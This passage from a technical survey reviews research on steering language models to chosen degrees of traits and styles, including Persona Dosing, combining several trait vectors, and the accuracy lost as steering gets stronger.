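with $\lambda = 0.9$ (a different quantity from the blending weight in the previous section). Suppose two predictions follow, 0.5 and 0.6, and the answer finally scores 0.8. Their weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81, so the target is 0.752. A hundred tokens from the end, the final score has a weight below 0.003%, and what $V$ learns about it there comes almost entirely through the chain of later predictions.

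While the model writes, the system adjusts the activations to bring the prediction to the requested degree $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\nabla_h\big(V(h)-\tau\big)^2 = h - 2\alpha\,\big(V(h)-\tau\big)\,\nabla_h V(h).$$

The push is proportional to the gap between the predicted and requested scores, and it reverses if the prediction overshoots. For example, if a single activation is $h = 1.6$ and $V(h) = 0.5h$, the predicted score is 0.8. With a requested score of $\tau = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the first step lowers the prediction to 0.65 and the next to 0.575. The gap halves each time, and the system stops when the prediction is within 0.0001 of the request. The user sets the strength with $\tau$, and $\alpha$ determines only how fast the prediction gets there. In the team's tests, the success rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.0% as $\alpha$ varied from 0.001 to 0.1.

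With several attributes, $V$ predicts a score for each, and the system reduces the sum of the squared gaps. The team tested two sets of prompts, each with five attributes scored from 0 to 4. HelpSteer2 contains general questions, and its attributes are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Code-UltraFeedback contains programming tasks, and its attributes are efficiency, style, explanation, instruction-following and readability. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B. Distance is the sum of how far the five scores are from their targets, and a hit means all five match.

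| Test | Target | Distance, no control | Distance, Pre-Control | Hits, prompting | Hits, Pre-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 4,4,4,2,2 | 2.19 | 2.16 | 5.39% | 7.96% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3,3,3,2,2 | 2.76 | 2.63 | 2.47% | 6.60% |
| HelpSteer2 | 4,4,4,3,3 | 3.12 | 3.02 | 1.20% | 1.81% |
| Code-UltraFeedback | 3,3,3,3,3 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 6.80% | 17.46% |
| Code-UltraFeedback | 2,2,2,2,2 | 2.95 | 1.95 | 6.06% | 30.68% |
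| Code-UltraFeedback | 2,3,3,2,3 | 2.24 | 2.17 | 1.85% | 2.77% |

Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 6.6% to 30.7% for their main targets, which they chose partly because those combinations are common in the data. The rates for two less common combinations are below 3%. Phi-4-mini, the other model, shows the same pattern, with rates of 8% to 26% on the main targets and under 3% on two others. The method did best when all five programming scores had to be equal, probably because the scores tend to rise and fall together. A target such as 2,3,3,2,3 requires changing some scores without changing the rest.

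In the first row, which is the case from the first section, exact hits rose but the average distance hardly moved. If the scores are whole numbers, each new hit removes at least one point of distance. Even if every new hit had been only one point away before control, the remaining answers would have averaged 2.29 points away before control and 2.35 after it, so the misses probably got slightly worse. The method helps users who need an exact match and can check for one, for example when generating training data. On HelpSteer2 it does almost nothing for users who take the first answer and want it to be roughly right, although the distance fell by a third on the programming target of all 2s.

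Part of the weakness may arise because the system brings $V$ to the requested value, but $V$ only approximates the reward model, which only approximates people's ratings. Zhang and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy here in return for speed. They also edit only the last layer, where a change can affect the choice of the next word but not the earlier layers' processing. Generation with this control takes about 4.5 times as long as with prompting.

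The team infers that quality held up partly from a drop in Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the answers share. For the target 3,3,3,2,2, it fell from 0.656 to 0.251, so the answers became less alike, which could mean richer or stranger writing. The target is also set below full helpfulness and correctness. In the team's example, the controlled model replaced a long breakdown of a sentence about backup power supplies with two plain sentences, which many users would prefer.

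### Persona Dosing: a calibrated dial

Jin and colleagues look up the strength setting for each request on a calibration curve they measured in advance. They don't adjust the strength during an answer.

Their edit is more flexible than a fixed vector. A trained network $v_\theta$ takes the current activation $h$ and a description $c$ of the trait, and gives the direction in which the activation should move. The activation then follows that direction for a flow time $T$:

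$$\frac{dh}{dt} = v_\theta(h,t,c).$$

In practice the system takes three equal steps in layer 20,

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{3}\,v_\theta\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{3}, c\right),\qquad k=0,1,2.$$

The direction that $v_\theta$ gives depends on the activation, and the system recomputes it after each step. If the direction were always the same, the method would be CAA with $\alpha = T$. One network handles all seven traits in a given model.

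The training data for each model contained 150 answers showing each trait and 200 general ones. For each example, the team drew $T$ at random between 0.5 and 2 but kept the same target answer, so training never linked $T$ to how strongly an answer showed the trait. A network that learned this objective perfectly would express the trait equally at 0.5 and at 2. This may explain why, in some models, much of the usable scale lies near or below 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, average sycophancy rose from 9 to 81 as $T$ rose from 0.21 to 0.74.

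The scale comes from calibration. The team tried 13 values of $T$ from 0 to 3, had the judge score ten answers to each of ten questions at every value, and averaged the scores. They then fitted the closest curve that never falls, a procedure called isotonic regression. Suppose settings of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 give average scores of 10, 30, 26 and 60. The scores 30 and 26 are out of order, so the fit replaces both with their average, and the curve runs 10, 28, 28, 60. To serve a request $r$, the system inverts the curve $\hat s$ by taking the smallest setting that reaches the requested score:

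$$T^*(r) = \inf\{T : \hat s(T) \ge r\}.$$

Linear interpolation between the points gives $T = 1.25$ for a request of 44 and $T = 0.5$ for a request of 28. The system rejects requests for 5 or 70 because they fall outside the measured range.

The sycophancy results for Qwen3-8B in the first section, with a mean error of 3.6 points, are among the better ones. In Llama, requests for 20, 40, 60 and 80 gave 9.3, 27.6, 65.4 and 80.8, so raising the request from 40 to 60 added 38 points. Qwen reached only 61.3 for hallucination when 80 was requested, and 23.9 for evil when 40 was requested. The mean errors of 4.7 to 6.2 points therefore include some large misses. Because the curves are steep and come from only ten questions, a modest difference between those questions and the new ones can shift the result by several points.

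The number of levels a model could reach also depended on the trait. All three models are optimistic by default, so each could reach only one of the four levels of optimism. Gemma-3-4B could reach none of the four levels of hallucination. A dial that could also subtract a trait might reach more of the low levels.

Most of the accuracy probably comes from the calibration rather than the new kind of edit, and a developer could add calibration to nearly any method of adjusting strength. Jin and colleagues calibrated CAA in the same way on Qwen and compared it with a further-trained version of their own controller. CAA reached 9 of 12 requests with a mean error of 8.2 points, and their controller reached 11 with a mean error of 6.2, but these averages cover different requests. On 17 requests that both methods could reach in Llama, targeting error did not differ significantly when scored by three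 other judge models, though all three scored the new method's text as 12 to 16 points more coherent.

The learned edit mainly extends the range of strengths a model can reach. At an average coherence of at least 75, its scores averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination reached 75 in Llama, 82 in Qwen and 86 in Gemma, compared with 42, 64 and 68 for CAA. In Qwen, the whole gain came from evil, where the maximum score was 3 with CAA and 72 with the learned edit. CAA did slightly better on sycophancy in Qwen and clearly better on hallucination.

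### Why a changed controller needs a new curve

The setting $T$ sets how long the activation follows the network's directions. If further training changes the network, the same $T$ moves the activation to a different point. When Jin and colleagues continued training the Qwen controller and measured the curve again, the $T$ needed for a requested sycophancy of 60 fell from 1.4864 to 0.8745.

They didn't measure the error from keeping the old curve, but their other results allow a rough estimate. The new controller scored 80.6 at $T = 1.1810$ and 95.6 at $T = 2$, so a user who asked for 60 with the old setting would probably have got between 81 and 96. That miss of 21 to 36 points is many times the usual targeting error, and the user would get no warning, because the text stays fluent. Measuring the new curves took 390 scored answers per trait.

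The same applies to anything else that changes how a setting affects the text. A new version of the underlying model does, and a new kind of task may too. When Subbiah and colleagues tuned vectors on short general questions and then used them for summaries and emails, many styles came out much weaker, although the tweet style came out stronger. Different judges scored the two sets of tasks on different scales, which may explain part of the change. Still, a curve measured on chat questions is not a safe guide to how formal an email will be.

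### Training small edits where they matter

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains small edits at the parts of a model that influence a preference. To find those parts, the researchers set the output of one component at a time to zero and measure how the preferred answer's lead over the alternative changes. One of their tests, ConFiQA, gives the model a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, and the preferred answer is the one in the passage. For 283 of 300 questions, Llama-3-8B had at least one attention layer that clearly helped the preferred answer and another that clearly hurt it. After DPO training, 11 of the 32 layers still hurt it on average.

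Some components also help on some questions and hurt on others. Layer 14 clearly helped on 40% of the questions and clearly hurt on 29%, although its average effect was close to zero. If styles work the same way, this could partly explain why a fixed edit affects some answers much more than others.

The team then freezes the model and trains an edit $g$ at a few chosen places, using a loss of the same form as DPO's:

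$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\, g(h).$$

The edits have between 256 and 16,384 trainable numbers in total, and a developer can remove them at any time. When GPT-J-6B summarised Reddit posts, a judge preferred its summaries to human-written ones 44.4% of the time before alignment, 62.1% after DPO and 61.7% with the edits alone. Adding edits to the DPO model raised that model's rate to 68.6%.

The timing of an edit can matter as much as its size. On ConFiQA, Llama's answers contained the right name about 82% of the time whether the system edited only the prompt's activations or kept editing while the model wrote. But the answer was the right name and nothing else 64.7% of the time when the system edited only the prompt's activations, and never when it kept editing.

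These edits have a strength setting $\alpha$, but the team usually picked the value that worked best on validation data. On film reviews, they measured a curve of positive sentiment against KL divergence, and the edits matched DPO's sentiment while changing the model slightly less. Nobody requested a specific degree of sentiment and checked whether the model produced it. A calibration curve like the one in Persona Dosing would be the obvious next step.

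### Which traits can be steered?

Every method above depends on the trait responding to the edit, and many traits don't respond well. Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on the same Llama-3.1-8B model. Steering was slightly better for personality traits (an average trait score of 90.8 against 87.9 for prompting) and for undesirable behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It was much worse for character types such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). They argue that a vector can change how a model speaks but can't supply the knowledge an impersonation needs.

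The study's own results don't fully fit this explanation, though it is plausible. When Bas and Novak varied the coefficient, character types and formatting styles peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and declined earlier. Steered answers also averaged 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted answers, so many of the high trait scores came with poor text.

Subbiah and colleagues found that styles which affect a whole text, such as formal tone, informal tone and bullet points, were among the easiest to steer in both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the hardest. The system adds the same vector at every token, but a rhyme matters only at the end of each line. Emojis worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama.

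A trait can also fail to respond because the model already shows it. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, sorted 53 traits by their score without steering and by the gain at the highest coefficient:

- natural traits start at 70 or more out of 100 and gain at most 10 points
- steerable traits start lower and gain at least 10
- intractable traits start lower and gain less than that, or the model won't produce the examples needed to make a vector

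In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were steerable, 24 were natural and 1 was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, only 18 were steerable, 29 were natural and 5 were intractable, not counting evil, for which the model refused to write examples. Empathy and all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. The largest gains were for hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy.

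Setting a moderate degree of a trait can mean lowering it, as when a developer wants a tutor with slightly less empathy than the default. Zeng and colleagues only added vectors, so "natural" means that the trait could not be raised much further, and leaves open whether it can be lowered smoothly. They think persona vectors are more useful for finding out how a model's behaviour is organised than for controlling it.

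Knowing in advance which traits will respond to steering would save a lot of work. Bas and Novak tested whether the distance between the positive and negative examples predicts success, and found no relationship (a correlation of −0.05). *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports a better predictor, which measures how directly a concept in the activations lines up with the model's output. Scores computed on a model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted how well steering worked in models with 7 and 8 billion, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.85. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small neural network could detect all five families of factual concepts, but they didn't line up with the output, and steering there had no effect. Facts may behave differently from styles, so for a trait like warmth the reliable test is still to steer the model and score what it writes.

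## Can several preferences be set to chosen degrees at once?

An AI tutor may need to be fairly warm, only slightly formal and very concise in the same answer. Three separate controls would work if each changed only its own trait, but changing one trait often changes others. Researchers have combined two or three traits with some success, but they have mostly pushed each trait as far up or down as it would go rather than setting it to a chosen degree.

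### Why one trait moves another

Traits occur together in the text models learn from. Formal writing, for example, tends to be harder to read, and in Chang and colleagues' rewriting tests, requests for harder text also produced more formal text. Similar links appear in models' activations. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made steering vectors for ten personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B and found that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point partly in the same direction. They suggest this is because training text often describes anxious people as inattentive or clumsy.

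A simple model shows what such an overlap does. Suppose a trait's strength grows in proportion to how far the activations extend along its direction, and that two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$. Adding $a$ times the first and $b$ times the second changes the two traits by

$$\Delta_1 = a + c\,b, \qquad \Delta_2 = b + c\,a.$$

With $c = 0.5$, raising nervousness by 1 also raises carelessness by 0.5. To raise only nervousness, the developer has to add 1.33 times the nervousness vector and subtract 0.67 times the carelessness vector. The combined edit has length $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is 1.15 here but 2.3 when $c = 0.9$. The developer can therefore cancel a correlation, but the more alike the traits are, the larger the edit has to be, and large edits tend to damage the text.

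This problem already appeared in *Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced AlignEZ, an early method for steering along several preference axes at once. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the guaranteed benefit shrinks as the direction for one axis overlaps more with the directions for the others.

Arithmetic can't help if no good answer has the requested combination of qualities. For example, an explanation of long division can't be both one sentence long and complete enough for a beginner.

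### The Pareto frontier

Suppose a model can give four answers to a question about fasting for a week, each scored out of 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness. Answer A scores 9 and 3, B scores 7 and 7, C scores 3 and 9, and D scores 5 and 6. B beats D on both scores. Switching from A, B or C to any other answer lowers at least one score, so these three form the Pareto frontier. A request for 9 and 9 lies beyond the frontier, so the model can't meet it.

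The frontier matters most when more of both traits is better. If the two traits were humour and formality, a user might want exactly 5 and 6, and D would be the right answer. Whether a model can match chosen degrees depends on the whole set of combinations it can reach, which is much harder to measure than the frontier.

More helpful answers tend to be less harmless. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025) used reward models to score answers from Phi-2, a small model, and found a rank correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness of −0.51 on prompts from the HH-RLHF dataset and −0.61 on prompts from SafeRLHF. But these correlations describe what the model usually writes, and a better combination of the two qualities may still be possible.

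Their method looks for such combinations without any training. For each objective, they collect answers with very high and very low rewards and ask a stronger model, such as GPT-4, to write one instruction that encourages the good answers and one that encourages the bad ones. At each step, the system compares the next-token probabilities under the two instructions, $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$, and adds up the ratios using the user's weights $w_i$:

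$$P(y_t) \propto \sum_i w_i\,\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, z_i^+, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, z_i^-, y_{<t})}.$$

If the helpful instruction makes a token three times as likely as its opposite does, and the harmless instruction makes it half as likely, the token scores 1.75 with equal weights and 1.0 with weights of 0.2 for helpful and 0.8 for harmless. The system considers only tokens that are already fairly probable, because a ratio between two tiny probabilities can be large without being meaningful.

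Varying the weights gave Phi-2 a frontier of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness instead of a single balance. The method also improved the frontiers of models already trained for this trade-off by other methods. With humour as a third objective, all three scores rose above those of the unsteered model. Phi-2 therefore had room to improve on both helpfulness and harmlessness, even though the two are negatively correlated. However, reward models also guided the choice of instructions, so some of the gain may come from exploiting their mistakes. The user also still sets a weight for each objective rather than the level it should reach.

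### Two requests in one prompt

In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) directly tested control over trait levels, using three pairs of traits that readers can easily tell apart: humour and persuasiveness, clarity and politeness, and formality and assertiveness. The prompt requested each trait at a level from 0 to 4. In the main tests, Llama-3.2-11B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B wrote arguments, stories and descriptions of structured data, with 75 test items for each task.

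For each item, a model wrote five texts, one at each level of the trait. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs, in both orders, and the team computed the rank correlation between the resulting ranking and the requested one. They then added a second trait to the prompt and varied the first while holding the second at each of its five levels in turn. The table gives the average correlations for stories, first with one trait in the prompt and then with two.

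| Trait (second trait) | Llama-3.2-11B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness (humour) | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Clarity (politeness) | 0.45 → −0.01 | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| Politeness (clarity) | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
| Formality (assertiveness) | 0.93 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
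| Assertiveness (formality) | 0.67 → 0.51 | 0.98 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.91 |

Every correlation fell, but by very different amounts. The correlation for clarity fell most in all three models. In arguments, Llama couldn't control clarity even when it was the only preference set (−0.02).

The team also drew the second trait's level at random for each text, which usually lowered the correlations only a little further. For humour in stories, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.33 in Llama and from 0.81 to 0.74 in Gemma. If a fixed level of persuasiveness made every story less funny by the same amount, the order of the five stories wouldn't change. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the model following the first request less closely when given a second, although a fixed second trait could also make the five texts more alike in the first trait, and so harder to put in order.

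Labroo and colleagues conclude that prompting controls single traits reasonably well but that models struggle to coordinate two, even when the traits should be separable. They call this a fundamental limitation of simple prompting, but "fundamental" seems too strong given Qwen's results, and they acknowledge that models above 14 billion parameters may behave differently. However, their measure is lenient because it checks only the order of the texts, not how far apart they are.

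### Adding vectors together

The simplest approach with steering vectors is to add one vector for each trait. Feng and colleagues tested this by holding the coefficient of the "outgoing" vector at 1 while varying that of the "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2. A judge scored both traits from 0 to 100.

| Coefficient for "compassionate" | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
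| 0 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 85.6 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 86.1 | 98.4 |

Extraversion moved by 1.9 points while agreeableness moved by 13.1. The two traits separated well, though agreeableness started so high that it had little room to rise. Feng and colleagues say that side effects also stay predictable for correlated traits such as nervousness and carelessness.

The range of each trait also limits which combinations are possible. In the same model, the self-interest score rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 at a coefficient of 2, so a request for self-interest of 50 fails regardless of what else the user requests. Carelessness rose from 2.8 to 83.8 between coefficients of 0 and 1, so moderate carelessness would need very fine adjustment of the coefficient.

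Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, had much worse results with plain addition. They steered Llama-3-8B on the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality. For each trait, they trained a simple classifier to tell high from low examples by their activations, and used its weights as the steering vector. Each vector is applied in a different layer, and an edit in an early layer changes the activations in all later ones. The later vectors are therefore applied to activations unlike any their classifiers were trained on.

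Sequential Adaptive Steering trains the vectors one after another. The training data for each new vector includes activations that the earlier vectors have shifted by random amounts, so the classifier has to find a direction that identifies its trait regardless of how strongly the earlier vectors are applied. This made the vectors much less correlated.

The team tested the method by trying to raise extraversion, raise neuroticism and lower agreeableness at the same time. The model gave short answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire, and GPT-4 scored them from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is, so lower is better.

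| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| The same, in random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

The sequential vectors moved all three traits several times as far as the separate vectors did, with far less damage to the text. Choosing the right layers mattered about as much as the training. Scores on two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, didn't change. But the team picked the coefficients that moved the traits furthest within a limit on perplexity, so the test gives little evidence about whether the method can set a trait to a chosen level, such as an extraversion of 3.8. The team also notes that the highest safe strength for each trait falls as more traits become active.

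Separately trained vectors don't always interfere this badly. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) combines vectors for the language of the answer, conciseness and a lower tendency to refuse in Llama-3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (14 and 32 billion). Each vector acts in the layer where it worked best alone, usually an early layer for language and a middle one for the other two. The score combines success on every attribute with the relevance of the answer and penalises failure on any of them.

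The vector for each attribute worked by itself, given the right layer and strength. The vectors for language and a lower tendency to refuse combined well, and they beat prompts for the same two attributes in all four models. Combining language and conciseness generally did worse than prompting, and results varied more between languages. Combining all three attributes again beat prompting, but results varied more between languages than with any two.

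The two wins over prompting are less impressive than they look because both combinations include the attribute that aligned models resist when prompted for it, and the prompted models often refused. Prompting was usually better for language and conciseness, which are easy to request in a prompt.

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles. The vectors in their study were, except that those for language and conciseness overlapped slightly in late layers. The results fit this explanation, but the evidence is fairly weak because the team added those two vectors in early and middle layers, not in the late layers where they overlapped. They also used only one strength per attribute in each model, so they succeeded in combining attributes but did not show that each can be set to a chosen degree.

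Setting degrees for several traits at once would also need more calibration. A curve for warmth measured at the default formality may be wrong when formality is at 80. Persona Dosing tried 13 settings for a single trait, and a full grid for three traits would have $13^3 = 2{,}197$ combinations. If side effects are as small and regular as in Feng's test, separate curves with a small correction might be enough. Pre-Control seldom hit its five-attribute targets exactly, which suggests that this won't always work.

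### Weak control or conflicting requests?

A joint request can fail because the control method is weak or because the requested traits conflict. If humour and persuasiveness conflicted in stories, every model should lose control of humour when the prompt also asks for persuasiveness. Llama's correlation fell by 0.45, but Qwen's fell by only 0.02, a drop that could easily be chance. So Llama's failure mostly reflects weak control. The models differ little in size, so training probably matters here too. Hoppe's experiment also suggests that weak control can make joint requests fail, since a better method reached much more of the same target on the same model.

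Other failures recur across models, which makes a real conflict between the preferences more likely. When Labroo's team asked for descriptions of structured data with a formality of 0, all three main models controlled assertiveness less well than at a formality of 4: 0.32 against 0.48 in Llama, 0.28 against 0.86 in Gemma and 0.61 against 0.87 in Qwen. Politeness was also hard to control in Gemma and Qwen when the requested clarity was 0, which is plausible because readers can't easily tell how polite a deliberately unclear text is. But models trained on similar text can share a weakness, so a shared failure doesn't prove that a combination is impossible.

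A more direct test is to look for text that meets the request. If skilled writers can produce a good story at humour 4 and persuasiveness 4, or if one appears among a hundred samples from the model, the request is possible and the control method failed to produce it. If neither happens, the user probably has to compromise. None of these studies ran this test, although sampling takes little compute and had already helped in Chang and colleagues' rewriting tests.

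## How much accuracy is lost as control gets stronger?

Published estimates of the accuracy loss range from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points, and estimates from two studies of the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same test differ by 17 points. Most of the evidence concerns activation steering, because its coefficient lets researchers raise the strength step by step on a fixed model. Strong settings usually lower accuracy, but how much depends heavily on the size and kind of edit and on how the model has to give its answers. Strengthening some traits, such as warmth, can also raise a model's error rate while barely changing its scores on standard tests.

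### What the tests measure

MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. ARC-Challenge contains the harder ARC science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. TriviaQA contains open-ended factual questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. GSM8K contains maths problems that take several steps to solve. Researchers use WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, to measure a model's perplexity (lower is better).

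Two studies can both report "accuracy on MMLU" but measure different things, because researchers can score a multiple-choice test in two ways. Some stop the model just before it answers and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, which takes a single prediction. Others let the model write out its reasoning and then look for the letter at the end. With the second method, a steered model may have to write hundreds of tokens while the edit is active, and one bad step can spoil the answer. An edit that adds a 2% chance of a mistake to each step would add about a 15% chance of a mistake to an eight-step problem.

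### Choosing a strength within a capability budget

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Deepanshu Raj treats the accuracy cost as a limit to set in advance, called the capability budget. The experiments apply CAA to four chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj steered each model towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, which makes 56 combinations. The procedure for each combination has four steps:

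1. Build the steering vector and pick the layer where it changes the behaviour most, ignoring capabilities.
2. Try four strengths, and measure accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag at each one.
3. Keep the strength that changes the behaviour most while staying within the budget. If no strength qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
4. Fix that setting and test it once more on new questions.

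In symbols, the third step chooses

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha}\; G(\alpha) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon.$$

Here $G$, the gain in behaviour, is the change in the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, counted as positive in the intended direction. $L_k$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on test $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. Raj calls the curve of best gain against budget a behaviour–capability frontier.

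A setting survived if, on the new questions, it still changed the behaviour and still stayed within its budget on all three tests.

| Capability budget | Combinations with any steering | Survived on new questions | Share of steered settings | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

When accuracy was allowed to drop by at most 1 point, more than half of the combinations had no acceptable strength. Raising the limit from 1 point to 3 added 31 usable settings, but raising it from 3 to 5 added only three. At the tightest limit, the change in behaviour persisted in 23 of the 24 steered settings, but accuracy stayed within the limit in only 9.

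Part of the low figure at 1 point comes from statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering makes a model get 2% of 1,500 questions newly wrong and another 2% newly right. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the confidence interval for the change extends about 1 point on either side, so this setting would fail a 1-point budget about half the time. A setting that passes the first check by luck will often fail the second. Testing a budget this tight reliably takes many more questions.

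The gains were also fairly modest. On new questions, steering changed the probability of the target answer by an average of 12 points across all the chosen settings. At the 3-point budget, Qwen2.5 had the most settings survive, 12 of 14, but steering changed its behaviour by only 8 points on average. Mistral had the fewest, 8 of 14, and its behaviour changed by 16 points. So a model can look robust partly because steering has little effect on it.

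### Losses outside the protected tests

The limit on accuracy loss applied to only three tests. When Raj ran the 3-point settings on GSM8K, which was not used to choose them, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 6.63%. Zhu and colleagues' blends of Qwen2.5-7B also lost far more accuracy on GSM8K than on MMLU.

The GSM8K test used only 64 questions, so a loss of 10 points is six or seven questions. For a single setting, that is close to the smallest loss one can distinguish from chance, and only 14 of the 56 results showed a clear loss. The average loss is more reliable than any single result, although every result uses the same 64 questions. It is also consistent with the finding that larger edits did more harm. The rank correlation between the relative size of the edit and the loss was 0.57 for GSM8K and 0.82 for text prediction.

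In written answers, the average hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, whether Raj steered towards hallucination or away from it. Steering against a fault can therefore make it slightly worse in written answers, even though the same edit reduced it on multiple-choice questions. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one answer ran past 4,096 tokens without ending, and all 12 involved Llama 3.1. The test used only 24 prompts per behaviour and a judge whose scores nobody had checked against human ratings, so the small rise in hallucination is suggestive at best.

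### Twenty-three methods and eleven side effects

CAA is one of the simplest ways to steer, and a better method might cost less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their test suite, SteerScope, has 15 measures. One scores how clearly an answer expresses the requested concept, from 0 to 2. Eleven track side effects:

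- fluency, and relevance to the user's instruction
- scores on MMLU, easy problems from the MATH test, SuperGLUE (language understanding) and IFEval (exact instructions such as a word limit)
- truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The other three cover performance in other languages and dependence on training data. To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues express each decline as a share of the measure's scale and take the average:

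$$\text{side effect}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j(0)-x_j(\alpha)}{s_j},$$

where $x_j(\alpha)$ is the score on measure $j$ at strength $\alpha$, oriented so that higher is better, and $s_j$ is the length of the scale.

Side effects generally grew as the concept became stronger. On both models, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without larger side effects. A second language model wrote the prompts, one for each concept. A-PSR, one of the strongest steering methods, imitates the effect of a prompt with learned edits in every layer. On the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2 and worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12% of their scales.

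The table shows part of the comparison for the smaller model, with English instructions. All three columns use scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt that names the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
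| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The difference of averages, essentially the method CAA and Persona Vectors use to build their vectors, gave a third of the prompt's gain and lost much more fluency. FLAS, a learned flow of the kind used in Persona Dosing, expressed the concept far better but often strayed from the question. Prompt wording also mattered, as the fixed prompt expressed the concept less than the tailored one and lost nearly three times as much relevance.

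Some of the lost relevance comes from the task itself. The concepts were mostly unrelated to the instructions, and the prompts told the model to include the concept even where it didn't answer the question. An answer about cooking will drift off topic if it has to mention court procedure, but it doesn't have to drift if it only needs to be formal. All the methods were tested on the same concepts, so the ranking is fair, but the size of the losses may be different for style.

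An average over eleven measures also depends on how much weight each one gets. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat the tailored prompt on both concept and side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, the tailored prompt was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of the draws for both models. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, that figure dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Someone who cares about a single capability might therefore find a steering method that suits them better.

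The prompt had only one strength, though, and A-PSR reached much higher strengths. A user who wants a concept expressed more strongly than a prompt achieves may still accept the extra side effects, and Yang and colleagues see this as the main reason to keep using steering.

### Weak edits that improve unrelated scores

On the 2-billion-parameter model, some weak edits raised MMLU accuracy slightly above the unsteered model's. To find out why, Yang and colleagues applied the same vectors in reverse. If any small disturbance helped, the reversed vectors should have helped too, but the gains disappeared or turned into losses. So the gain seems to come from an overlap between the concept and whatever the test requires.

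A weak edit for one concept may improve MMLU accuracy, while an equally weak edit for another may reduce it. Modest settings therefore don't necessarily reduce accuracy, but a curve measured on one trait is a poor guide to another.

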